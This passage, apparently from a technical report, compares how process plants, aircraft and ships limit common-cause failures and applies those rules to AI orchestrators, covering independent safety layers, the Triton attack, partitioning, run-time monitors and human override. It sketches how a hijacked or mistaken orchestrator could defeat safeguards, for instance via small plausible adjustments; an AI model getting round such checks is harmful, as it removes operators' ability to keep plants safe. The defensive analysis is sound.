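Marszal sums this up by saying that the analysis may count at most two things that depend on the control system, either the cause and one layer of protection or two layers. In the heater, the flow control might fail and starve the tubes of liquid. An alarm on the control system's screens could then warn an operator that the tubes are too hot, and the control system could also switch to the minimum flame. The cause, the alarm and the minimum flame all depend on the control system, so the analysis may credit the alarm or the minimum flame but not both. If the cause were instead a broken pump that staff switch on by hand, the analysis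 could credit both.

The layers must also pass a test of independence under clause 9.3.5. The minimum flame would probably fail it in the first case, because it normally uses the same flow sensor as the control loop that has just failed. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two layers may share the control system's processor but nothing else, so each needs its own sensors, input and output cards, and valves or other final devices.

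IEC lists the numerical limit among the changes in the standard's second edition, published in 2016. An older textbook table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) credits the control system only if it is unrelated to the event that started the sequence. Marszal says the committee thought that allowing only one thing through the control system would be too restrictive.

The limit is two layers because they share a processor. Marszal's calculations show that two layers sharing only a processor can still reduce risk a hundredfold, but three cannot reduce it a thousandfold. As an invented example, suppose each layer's own equipment fails 1 time in 20 and the shared processor fails 3 times in 1,000. Two layers would both fail about 1 time in 180, which is better than the 1 in 100 the standard lets engineers claim. Three would all fail about 1 time in 320, far more often than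 the 1 in 1,000 needed for a thousandfold reduction. Adding more layers would barely help, because the processor alone would still disable all of them 1 time in 333.

An orchestrator would probably be much less reliable than a processor as a shared component. If it made the relevant mistake 1 time in 20, two layers that depended on it would both fail about 1 time in 19. A limit of two would then be too high, and engineers might reasonably give the orchestrator no credit.

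The standard does not limit how much equipment an ordinary control system may run. One system can operate thousands of loops across a refinery, provided the analysis does not rely on it too heavily in any one accident. A domain limit would instead restrict what the system commands, which could give a very different result.

Suppose an orchestrator sets the flow of liquid to the heater, filters the operators' alarms and schedules maintenance on the spare pump. One wrong conclusion could lead it to cut the flow too far, dismiss the temperature alarm and take the spare pump out of service. All three actions concern the same heater, so a limit of one domain might allow them. But if engineers applied the IEC 61511 rule for control systems to the orchestrator, it would be the cause of the accident and would also undermine two safeguards, one more than the standard allows. Another orchestrator might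 run ten unrelated units and never affect more than one part of any accident sequence.

Counting this way would therefore catch a danger that a domain limit misses, but it takes more work, because someone has to trace each serious accident in advance and find every point at which the orchestrator could affect it. Process plants already analyse accidents this way, while the owner of an office building would probably have to start from scratch. In either case, the analysis would miss any accident that nobody had imagined.

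### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex model, in which three processors run the same program and compare results. They were separate machines from the ordinary control system, but engineers programmed them from a workstation reachable from the plant's wider network. The attackers were already in that network and used it to take over the workstation.

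Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked changes to its program, but someone had left it in the programming position. This let the attackers load their own code, now known as Triton, which could have let them disable or alter the shutdown functions. Instead, the malware caused faults, and the controllers shut the plant down twice, with no injuries. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported that a check comparing the code on the processors had failed.

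The controllers' fail-safe design worked well, but it reacted to a flaw in the attackers' code. Without that flaw, the plant might have kept operating with no reliable shutdown system, and its operators might not have known.

The plant's SIS was nominally separate, which would have helped if a sensor had broken or a control computer had crashed, the kinds of failure that the SIL probabilities describe. The separation could not stop an intruder with a network route to both systems. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 had already added a requirement to assess the SIS for deliberate attacks, but an assessment helps only if staff close the routes it identifies and turn the key.

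Triton did not involve AI, but an orchestrator on the same network could have reached the same workstation. If its owner had authorised the orchestrator only to schedule production, an inspector might have counted one domain. But someone who hijacked it could have used it to reach other systems, including the SIS. To check that the SIS was separate, the inspector would have had to trace the network connections and look at the key switch.

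### Permission to cut production or request a shutdown

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, proposes limiting AI's authority. AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, but it should not be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. Permissions to lower production targets and to request a shutdown appear to fall within this limit, but that depends on how engineers connect them.

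An AI that may only lower production targets sends its commands to the ordinary control system. If it has no route to the SIS, it does not break the separation requirement. However, lower production is not always safer. Suppose the heater normally receives 100 tonnes of liquid an hour, and the AI reduces this to 40 while the burner stays at full power. Less liquid has to carry away the same heat, so the tubes may overheat, which is the accident that the low-flow shutdown exists to prevent.

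The risk analysis should therefore treat a mistake by this AI as a control failure that can start an accident. Engineers may then credit the control system with only one layer of protection. A command gateway could enforce a minimum flow and require the burner to turn down first. It would need current readings from the heater, because the wording of a command does not show whether it is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) makes the same point about commands to industrial machines. The gateway should also limit the total change over time. Koelemij warns that a series of small adjustments, each plausible by itself, can use up a plant's safety margin.

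An AI that may only request a shutdown could send the request to an operator, who then decides. It could also request an orderly shutdown from the ordinary control system. Neither arrangement connects the AI to the SIS, so neither breaks the requirement.

A direct request from the AI to the SIS can also be acceptable if it can only add a reason to shut down. The logic solver would close the fuel valve if the flow was low or if the AI requested a shutdown. If the AI crashed or wrongly concluded that the plant was safe, the flow sensor would still trigger the shutdown. Engineers would have to show that the connection could not carry a reset or bypass command, and that a flood of faulty messages could not disturb the logic solver.

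If the AI must instead agree before the SIS acts, the plant might avoid some expensive false alarms, but its protection would be less reliable. Suppose the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100 and, independently, the AI wrongly withholds its agreement 1 time in 20. The combined system would fail about 6 times in 100, about six times as often as the shutdown system alone. The AI's power to block a shutdown would also clearly break the separation requirement.

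An AI that can only request a shutdown can still cause losses, because a false request stops production and the plant must then restart. One refinery may accept this for the sake of extra caution. But if one orchestrator could send the same request to every refinery in a region, a single wrong conclusion could interrupt the region's fuel supply, even if every SIS worked as designed.

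## Aircraft: many functions on one partitioned computer

Process plants use separate equipment for their safety-instrumented systems. Aircraft makers once similarly separated almost every function, then moved many functions onto shared computers. Regulators accepted this under conditions that show what can and cannot be consolidated safely.

### The Boeing 787's common core

In older airliners, each function usually had its own box, with its own processor, power supply and wiring. A fault in the fuel-measurement box could not stop the navigation box. But the boxes were heavy, and airlines had to stock spares for all of them. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces many of these boxes with a few general-purpose computers that run the functions as programs.

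The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, has a Common Core System with two cabinets of processors. Smaller units around the aircraft collect signals from nearby sensors and pass commands to nearby equipment, and a shared network links them to the cabinets. The programs in the cabinets include flight management, which calculates the route and target speeds, and others for fuel measurement and cabin air. Boeing estimated that integrated modular avionics (IMA) reduced the aircraft's weight by about 2,000 pounds (900 kg).

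Boeing put the computers that turn the pilots' commands into movements of the rudder, elevators and ailerons in their own cabinets, separate from the common core.

The shared network is also a coupling factor, because one flaw in it can affect many functions. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch 787s off and on periodically, because after 51 days of continuous power the common core could lose its check for out-of-date data. If a network switch also failed, the cockpit displays might show an old airspeed or altitude without warning the pilots.

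### How partitioning contains a stalled program

The 787's common core follows ARINC 653, an industry standard for running several programs on one aircraft computer. Each program runs in a partition with a fixed area of memory and fixed periods of processor time. If a program tries to write outside its own memory, the hardware blocks the attempt, and the operating system can restart that program without disturbing the others.

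For processor time, the operating system repeats a schedule that engineers fix before the aircraft flies. This invented schedule lasts 100 milliseconds (ms):

| Time in each cycle | Program that runs |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Flight management |
| 20–50 ms | Cockpit displays |
| 50–65 ms | Fuel measurement |
| 65–85 ms | Cabin air |
| 85–100 ms | Maintenance records |

Suppose the fuel program enters an endless loop at 55 ms. A hardware timer interrupts it at 65 ms, so the cabin air program starts on time, whereas on an office computer the loop might slow everything else down. The fuel program may still be stuck when its next turn starts at 150 ms, but it can only waste its own 15 ms. The other programs run as before, although any that use fuel readings must detect that the readings have stopped changing.

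This guarantee wastes some capacity. If the fuel program finishes at 52 ms, the processor may sit idle for the next 13 ms. A reading for the cockpit displays that arrives at 50 ms, just as the displays' turn ends, has to wait until 120 ms. But engineers can calculate that 70 ms delay in advance, and no fault in another program can lengthen it.

The guarantee is harder to provide on a processor with several cores, because programs running at the same time compete for access to memory, and one can slow another without changing its data. European and US regulators have issued separate guidance on this. Partitioning also cannot keep programs running when their processor fails, so an aircraft needs a second processor for any function it must not lose.

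### Who has to prove what

DO-297, a guidance document from 2005, divides the work of certifying a shared computer. The computer's supplier shows that the partitions work. Each program's supplier shows that the program does its job within its allotted memory and time, and an integrator shows that the programs work together. The aircraft maker shows that the whole system is safe in the aircraft. A supplier can later change the cabin air program without repeating all the tests of flight management, as long as the new version stays within its limits.

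DO-178C, published in 2011, defines five levels for aircraft software, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Software must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Partitioning lets programs of different levels share a computer. Without it, a maintenance program would have to meet the same level as the most critical program on the same computer, because a fault in either could disable both.

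The overall safety rule for large airliners applies to the whole aircraft. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. European rules already stated both conditions, and the FAA wrote the second explicitly into its main system safety rule in 2024. Regulators' guidance gives these targets:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
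|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted the systems in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 250 years to fly a billion hours.

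Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing. To be 95% confident of it, engineers would need about 3 billion test hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 rigs running day and night about 340 years. DO-178C therefore sets standards for how thoroughly developers specify, review and test software, instead of setting a failure rate.

The single-failure rule limits the consequences of a failure rather than the number of functions on a computer. A manufacturer may put dozens of functions on one computer if losing them all together would not be catastrophic, but may not combine even two if losing both would destroy the aircraft.

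### Different processors in the Boeing 777

Duplicate computers do not help if they share the flaw that causes the failure. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, therefore uses backups of different designs, an approach called dissimilar redundancy. It has three primary flight computers, each with three processors of different makes, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Boeing's supplier also used different compilers, the tools that translate source code into processor instructions. A design flaw in one make of processor should leave the other two working.

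The three flight computers compare their commands and use the middle value. If they calculate elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 15 degrees, the aircraft uses 2.1. A single wrong answer, however large, cannot move the elevator outside the range of the other two.

But the processors run programs compiled from the same source code, so a mistake in that code could appear in all nine. Using independent programming teams might not have prevented a shared mistake, since they could all have misread an ambiguous specification, as Ron and colleagues' coding agents did.

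Boeing also provided a backup that does not depend on the flight computers. Pilots can switch to a direct mode, in which simpler electronics carry their commands to the control surfaces. Cables also link the cockpit to the horizontal stabiliser and a pair of spoilers on the wings. For an AI orchestrator, the nearest equivalent is probably ordinary local controllers that staff can operate without it, rather than a second AI model.

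### Wrong data on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

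The final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to two faults. The aircraft had three units that measured airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One of them began sending brief false readings, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. For example, the digital code for an altitude of 37,012 feet, if labelled as angle of attack, would mean about 50 degrees. The unit marked the false angle readings as valid.

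The second fault was in the flight control computers, which normally compared all three angle readings and used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike well, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it. On Flight 72, they pushed the nose down in response to a dangerously high angle that did not exist.

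The A330's flight computers and measuring units were separate boxes. The faulty unit did not overwrite the flight computers' memory or use up their processor time, so partitioning would not have prevented the accident. The false readings arrived through a connection that the computers needed for normal flight. The flight computers had a check for bad data, but its designers had not fully considered frequent spikes. Airbus did not find the problem in its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests or simulations.

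The aircraft still met the certification target. ATSB judged that the flaw was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome, so it classed the flaw as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one known case, or about one per 28 million flight hours, which is below the limit of one per 10 million. One event is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but it shows that an accident can injure more than 100 people even when the aircraft meets the target. Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that bad data from any one unit would not affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

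The rule also depends on someone judging the severity correctly beforehand. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS could push the nose down based on readings from one angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, so the single-failure rule did not prohibit relying on one sensor. False readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

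### Sharing a computer and sharing authority

Sharing a computer does not give the programs in the 787's cabinets authority over one another's equipment, whereas an orchestrator would have that authority across systems. The fuel program, for example, cannot adjust the cabin air just because it runs on the same processor as the cabin air program.

Suppose an airline replaced the maintenance program in the 100-millisecond schedule with an orchestrator that could send commands to the fuel and cabin air programs. Partitioning would handle its failures very differently:

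| What the orchestrator does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Enters an endless loop | The other programs run on time and keep their last settings |
| Tries to overwrite the fuel program's memory | The hardware blocks it |
| Wrongly concludes that the aircraft has landed, and tells the other programs to release cabin pressure and stop the fuel pumps | The operating system delivers both commands on time |

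In the last case, every partition is working properly. The cabin air program or a command gateway could still refuse the command if it checked the altitude and found that the aircraft was flying. But the check would fail if it relied on the orchestrator's report that the aircraft had landed, or on the faulty sensor that had misled the orchestrator.

Aircraft already give some programs authority over several functions. On many airliners, the flight management system sends targets to both the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power. Pilots can disconnect both, but an override helps only if it reaches the program that is giving the wrong command. On Flight 72, the flight control computers commanded the first pitch-down about two minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

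A limit on the number of functions per computer would have prohibited the 787's common core without preventing the accident on Flight 72. A limit on how many functions one program may command would address the orchestrator's mistake, but it could also prohibit ordinary flight management. Applying the single-failure rule to the orchestrator's conclusions would be more precise. Engineers would assume that the orchestrator reached the worst plausible wrong conclusion and sent every command it was allowed to send. If the result could be catastrophic, they would have to reduce its authority or add an independent check, even if they expected the mistake to be rare.

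### Proposed rules for machine learning

Machine learning makes certification harder, even for a program with only one function. Under DO-178C, developers trace their code to written requirements. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, and nobody can trace each of them to a requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that assurance for machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

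An international group of companies, researchers and regulators is writing a standard to fill this gap, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In the first stage, developers design and validate the model, and in the second they implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). The second stage matters because a model that worked on a developer's computer may behave differently on an aircraft's. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

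The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

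In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a direct link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

The strictness of the requirements depends on this level and on how much harm a failure could cause. Neither factor includes the number of functions the AI controls. An orchestrator for cabin lighting and entertainment could therefore face lighter requirements than an AI that controlled only the elevators.

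EASA told the trade publication Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would prohibit safety-related AI from learning during operation (*Navigating the Runway*). Developers could retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a documented process. A platform that learned from one aircraft and immediately changed its behaviour on all the others would break the ban on learning during operation. But a reviewed update could still introduce the same undiscovered mistake across a whole fleet.

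EASA has also begun to consider systems that operate without a person present. In June 2026, it opened a draft concept paper on Level 3 for comment (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are not general law, but EASA has applied earlier ones to individual certification projects through special conditions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes a proposal for an independent system to take over some of the oversight a person would normally provide. According to the post, the draft covers AI built for specific jobs and allows ready-made language models only under strict limits on how critical their function may be. An orchestrator with an open-ended instruction to run the aircraft efficiently would fit poorly within that scope.

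The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI, at its current maturity, even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. EASA is more open to automation, but it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to take over. On Flight 72 the crew responded promptly and appropriately, but no pilot could have intercepted a command that lasted less than two seconds.

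Most of the uses EASA is considering are much narrower than orchestration. The examples in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* include spotting other aircraft, recognising a runway during landing and detecting wildlife at an airport. Ryan describes a cockpit system that helps crews compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot.

US policy relies more on discussions about individual projects. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) requires AI to be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. The FAA also planned to tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early, according to Unmanned Airspace. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's repository, recommends new standards and certification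 processes specific to AI.

The research report assesses techniques including run-time assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the AI during flight and takes control if the AI approaches a safety limit. Developers can certify the simpler program by established methods, without predicting everything the AI might do. For an orchestrator, the monitor would need its own measurements and would have to check the combined effect of commands to several functions.

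## Ships: independent controls and the 2026 autonomous ship code

A cargo ship may be days from port, so its crew have to deal with most failures themselves. Ship rules have therefore long relied on someone being able to walk to a machine and work it by hand. Regulators are now deciding how to keep that protection on ships with few or no people aboard.

### Four independent systems for one engine

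The main US rules on automated ship machinery are in title 46, part 62 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Vital System Automation*. They cover US tankers and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tons, among others. A vital system is one essential to the safety of the ship and the people aboard, such as propulsion, electrical power, fire protection or flood protection.

Section 62.30-5, under the heading *Reliability and Safety Criteria, All Automated Vital Systems*, divides the controls of each vital system into four parts and requires them to be independent, so that each does its job whatever the state of the others. For a diesel engine that drives one propeller, the four parts might be:

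| Part | On the engine | If only this part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Primary control | The lever on the bridge and the electronics behind it | The engine keeps its last speed and direction, and an alarm sounds |
| Alternate control | Hand controls beside the engine | The bridge lever still works |
| Safety control | Automatic shutdown if the engine runs too fast or loses oil pressure | The engine keeps running without this protection, and an alarm sounds |
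| Alarms and instruments | Warnings and gauges | The engine keeps running, and the failure itself sets off an alarm |

The four parts may share most sensors, so one oil pressure sensor could feed both the alarm and the automatic shutdown. But the sensor that the primary control uses to regulate engine speed must be physically separate from those for safety and alarms. Otherwise, as with the flow sensor on a process plant's heater, one false reading could both make the engine run too fast and stop the shutdown from acting.

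The rule is stricter for the guarded control that lets a person stop the engine from the bridge. This control must be physically separate from every other system. The primary control, safety control, alarms and instruments also need two independent sources of power.

The heater shuts down if its safety system loses power, but a ship's engine normally keeps running, because a ship without propulsion may drift onto rocks. The US rules forbid an automatic shutdown if it would stop the ship and limiting the engine instead would be safe. A refinery might therefore reasonably let an orchestrator request a shutdown, but the same permission could be dangerous on a ship in a narrow channel.

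### What the US rules let one computer control

Section 62.30-5 mostly separates the parts of one vital system and does much less to separate vital systems from each other. When automation replaces crew in the engine room, the US rules require a single control centre for propulsion, electrical power, and the fire and flood protection of the machinery spaces. One computer may also serve both vital and non-vital systems if the vital ones have priority. Fire alarms, however, must be independent of the alarms for automated machinery.

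The main protection against a shared failure is a general requirement that no single failure in a control, alarm or instrument system, including its logical consequences, may prevent a vital system from continuing or being restored. An interruption is acceptable if the crew can end it.

Suppose an orchestrator controls the engine, the generators and the pumps that remove floodwater, and a wrong conclusion leads it to give bad commands to all three. The ship might pass the test because each system has manual controls, but two engineers could not work all three at once if the controls were in different places. Before the Coast Guard accepts automation as a reason for a smaller crew, it considers whether the crew could handle a control failure. An owner could likewise let an orchestrator command only as many vital systems as the crew can take over at the same time.

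Two other requirements would restrict an orchestrator directly. Alarm lights may be dimmed, but a required alarm can otherwise be quietened only by a person acknowledging it, so an AI agent could not dismiss these alarms as nuisances. Owners also need Coast Guard approval to change control or alarm logic after the system has passed its tests. If an orchestrator's model counted as part of that logic, its supplier could not update it without that approval.

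Some of the detail comes from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, which is a private organisation that inspects ships and writes technical rules for them. The US regulations adopt parts of ABS's 2020 rules as law, including those for transferring control of the engine between the bridge and other locations.

### How a cross-connection defeats redundancy

Drilling and diving vessels often have to stay in one spot without an anchor. A dynamic positioning (DP) system holds a vessel in place by measuring its position and adjusting propellers called thrusters. If the system fails during a dive, the vessel may drag the lines that carry the divers' breathing gas.

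The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines three classes of DP system in its *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017). A class 1 vessel may lose its position after a single fault. A class 2 vessel must hold its position after any single fault in an active component, such as a generator or thruster. A class 3 vessel must also hold its position if fire or flooding disables everything in one compartment.

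Designers usually meet the class 2 and 3 requirements by dividing the equipment into two groups, each able to hold the vessel in position on its own. The Marine Technology Society's *Addressing C³EI² to Eliminate Single Point Failures* (2021) explains that the vessel then drifts away only if both groups fail. A single fault can cause this only if something carries its effects from one group to the other, often a link between them called a cross-connection.

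Suppose each group has its own 24-volt supply, and an engineer connects an alarm panel to both so it keeps working if either supply fails. A short circuit in the panel would draw a heavy current from both supplies. A fuse should disconnect the panel, but before it does, the voltage would drop in both groups, and the thruster controllers on both sides might shut down.

According to the Marine Technology Society, people often mistake cross-connections for extra redundancy. In an invented example, two independent groups are each out of action 1% of the time, so both are out together 0.01% of the time. A shared backup supply halves each group's own outages, but a fault in the backup disables both groups 0.1% of the time, which makes joint outages about ten times as common.

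| Chance at a random moment that | Without the shared backup | With the shared backup |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group is down | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 170 |
| Both groups are down | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 980 |

The crew would see fewer faults in each group and might conclude that the vessel was safer, even though it would be about ten times as likely to lose both groups.

The society describes 25 incidents, a few of them found during tests. It does not name the vessels or estimate how common such failures are, so the list is mainly useful as evidence of how they happen. On one vessel, a shared backup supply sent too high a voltage to the thruster controllers and damaged all of them. On a class 3 diving vessel, a broken network part gave a standby power-management computer false data about the main one. When the main computer later failed, the standby took over, rearranged the power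 system according to the false data and blacked out the ship.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications* (2013), reported that a class 2 vessel had drifted off position while its divers were underwater. A single fault had probably blocked the internal communications of its dynamic positioning (DP) system. Such systems often have two data networks in case one fails, but a faulty module connected to both can block both if it keeps transmitting.

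### Whether an orchestrator is a cross-connection

An orchestrator that commands both groups is a common point, the Marine Technology Society's term for something the groups share. Like a cross-connection, it lets one fault reach both groups. The society accepts that designers cannot eliminate every common point. One of its examples is the DP control system, which has to coordinate thrusters in both groups.

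DP practice therefore allows one controller to span both groups, but only under strict conditions. Operators must be able to control each thruster individually without the DP control system. A thruster that fails must not push harder or in a different direction. In classes 2 and 3, designers should keep connections between redundant systems to a minimum and make them fail to the safest state.

For these classes, IMO also treats a reasonably probable accidental action as a single fault. For an orchestrator, this would work much like the single-failure rule for aircraft. An orchestrator that could stop the generators in both groups would not meet the requirement unless something independent blocked the command.

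Giving each group its own orchestrator would help against drifting, but not against a drive-off, in which thrusters push the vessel out of position. One malfunctioning group can cause a drive-off, so the designer would also have to limit how much thrust each orchestrator could command.

Even an AI system that only reads data can connect the groups. The Marine Technology Society warns about networks installed for operators' screens and believed to have no part in control. When testers flooded a supply vessel's network with traffic, both DP controllers stopped and the vessel drifted, because the network's protection was not properly configured. A system that reads from both groups should therefore receive its data through one-way links.

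Crews can also change the connections to suit the work. During a dangerous task, they may isolate cross-connections for the most reliable arrangement. When losing position would not threaten people, the vessel or the environment, they may reconnect them, for example to run fewer engines. An orchestrator could manage all the generators on the way to a site, then lose access to one group before a dive. The crew could test the disconnect switch each time, but could never test a language model's response to every situation.

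### The Autonomous Ships Code

In May 2026, the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) as resolution MSC.595(111). It covers ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if a crew on board handles everything else. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

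The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to collect experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that into force on 1 January 2032. The classification society DNV, in *IMO MSC 111* (2026), calls 2032 the earliest date and reports that IMO may need to revisit it. The work is already behind IMO's original targets of 2025 for the voluntary code and 2028 for the mandatory one, which are given in *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, a position paper from IACS, the international association of classification societies.

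The Code sets goals and leaves much of the engineering detail to classification societies and the flag state, the country where an owner registers a ship. Existing class rules fit autonomous ships poorly. In a 2017 review, IACS found that 191 of its resolutions required people on board. It considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships.

The Code's approach to failure starts with an operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and under which conditions. An autonomous ship that loses one of its radars but can still operate within its envelope is in a degraded state and may continue. If fog then makes the remaining radar inadequate, the ship should enter a fallback state chosen in advance, such as moving slowly or anchoring. Contingency plans cover cases where the fallback is not enough.

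Designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. They should protect against these with independent layers, using more where the risk is greater. This addresses common-cause failure without counting how many functions a system controls.

The Code also covers systemic failures, which can come from unforeseen interactions between parts as well as from a broken part. If an orchestrator misread one system's data and gave bad commands to another, that would probably count as a systemic failure. IMO wants redundant subsystems to keep a ship working through such failures, but a second copy of the same orchestrator might not do that.

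Complete isolation would not satisfy the Code either. Under the Code, the navigation system should coordinate with other systems so that they do not give conflicting commands. For example, navigation might need full power to avoid a collision while an energy-saving program is shutting down a generator. An orchestrator could settle that conflict, but so could a fixed rule that gives navigation priority.

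People must be able to override an autonomous navigation system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it. An emergency control that sent its message through the orchestrator would fail this requirement. Crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over and have enough time and information to understand the situation.

A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, and each ship may have only one master at a time. The master may work from a remote centre only if nobody is on board. The master must have a means of intervening, and approves both the voyage plan and any changes the navigation system makes to it.

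### The unmanned-bridge study

Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that interest has moved from ships with nobody aboard towards supervised ships. One study is examining how far a crewed ship can go in that direction. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that ABS, Polaris Shipping, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation systems, signed the agreement for the study in June.

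Their concept would leave the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier empty during low-risk parts of a voyage, such as an open-ocean passage. Avikus will define what the navigation system must do, and HD Hyundai will identify changes to the ship's design. Polaris will use its fleet's records to measure how quickly crews respond, among other things. ABS will review safety and look for gaps in the regulations, so it is both a partner in the study and the independent reviewer.

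Response time matters because, under the Code, people should be able to take over safely. Suppose the ship is sailing at 14 knots when its sensors first detect a small, motionless fishing boat 3 nautical miles ahead. It would reach the boat in about 13 minutes. If an officer needed five minutes to get to the bridge and another five to understand the situation, only about three would remain to turn a very large ship. The navigation system would therefore have to begin avoiding the boat by itself, with the officer as a backup.

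An empty bridge may also weaken the protection of other systems. The US rules allow a ship to leave its engine room unattended for periods, partly because urgent alarms go to the officer on the bridge. Those rules may not apply to Polaris's ships, but any ship with a similar arrangement would need to send the alarms elsewhere if its bridge were empty. Under the US rules, the alarms also go to the engineers' cabins, but an engineer woken by one might not know what the ship was about to do.

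Patrick Ryan, ABS's chief technology officer, says the difficulty lies in interactions between autonomous navigation, the ship's design and conditions while the bridge is empty, not in any single system. The study could therefore produce useful evidence about orchestrators, although it is mainly about autonomous navigation. So far it is only a concept study, and the partners plan to publish a technical report. MarineLink does not mention a sea trial.

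### Remote centres and the number of ships

None of the US automation rules, IMO's DP guidelines or the Code limits how many functions or ships one system may control. The Code instead regulates the remote centre from which people operate the ships. A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship, and each ship needs its own document stating the minimum staff. A centre with several ships also needs a plan showing how its staff will share the work.

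Under the Code, adding a ship can reopen a centre's approval. For example, a centre approved to control one ship may need a review of the original assumptions if it adds a second. The form that accompanies each certificate also has a space for restrictions on the centre, so a flag state could set a limit for a particular centre even though the Code sets no general limit.

Each ship's flag state certifies the remote centre that operates it, according to DNV. A centre operating ships from five countries would therefore answer to five authorities, each with most reason to examine its own ships. The shared staffing plan lets them see the centre's whole operation, because every authority whose ships the plan covers must approve it. IACS is still considering whether to write recommendations for remote centres.

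Staffing is probably the strongest practical limit. Dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship during an emergency and keep it until the emergency ends. The Code does not limit a master to one ship. Suppose a centre runs ten ships and has enough staff to handle two emergencies at once. That may be adequate if the ships fail independently, but a faulty update to their shared orchestrator could cause ten emergencies at the same time.

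The Code provides some protection against this. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship must raise an alarm, and a failure of the centre must not put any ship in an unsafe state. If someone breaks into the centre's systems, a separate mechanism should cut the centre off. Each ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another location.

These measures depend on fallback states that remain safe when many ships use them together. One ship that slows down and anchors beside a busy channel may cause little trouble, but ten doing so within an hour could block the channel or leave too little room to anchor. Assessing each ship alone might miss this, so the authorities approving the centre would need to examine what happens when all its ships lose their orchestrator at once.

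## Power grids: limiting what one failure can take away

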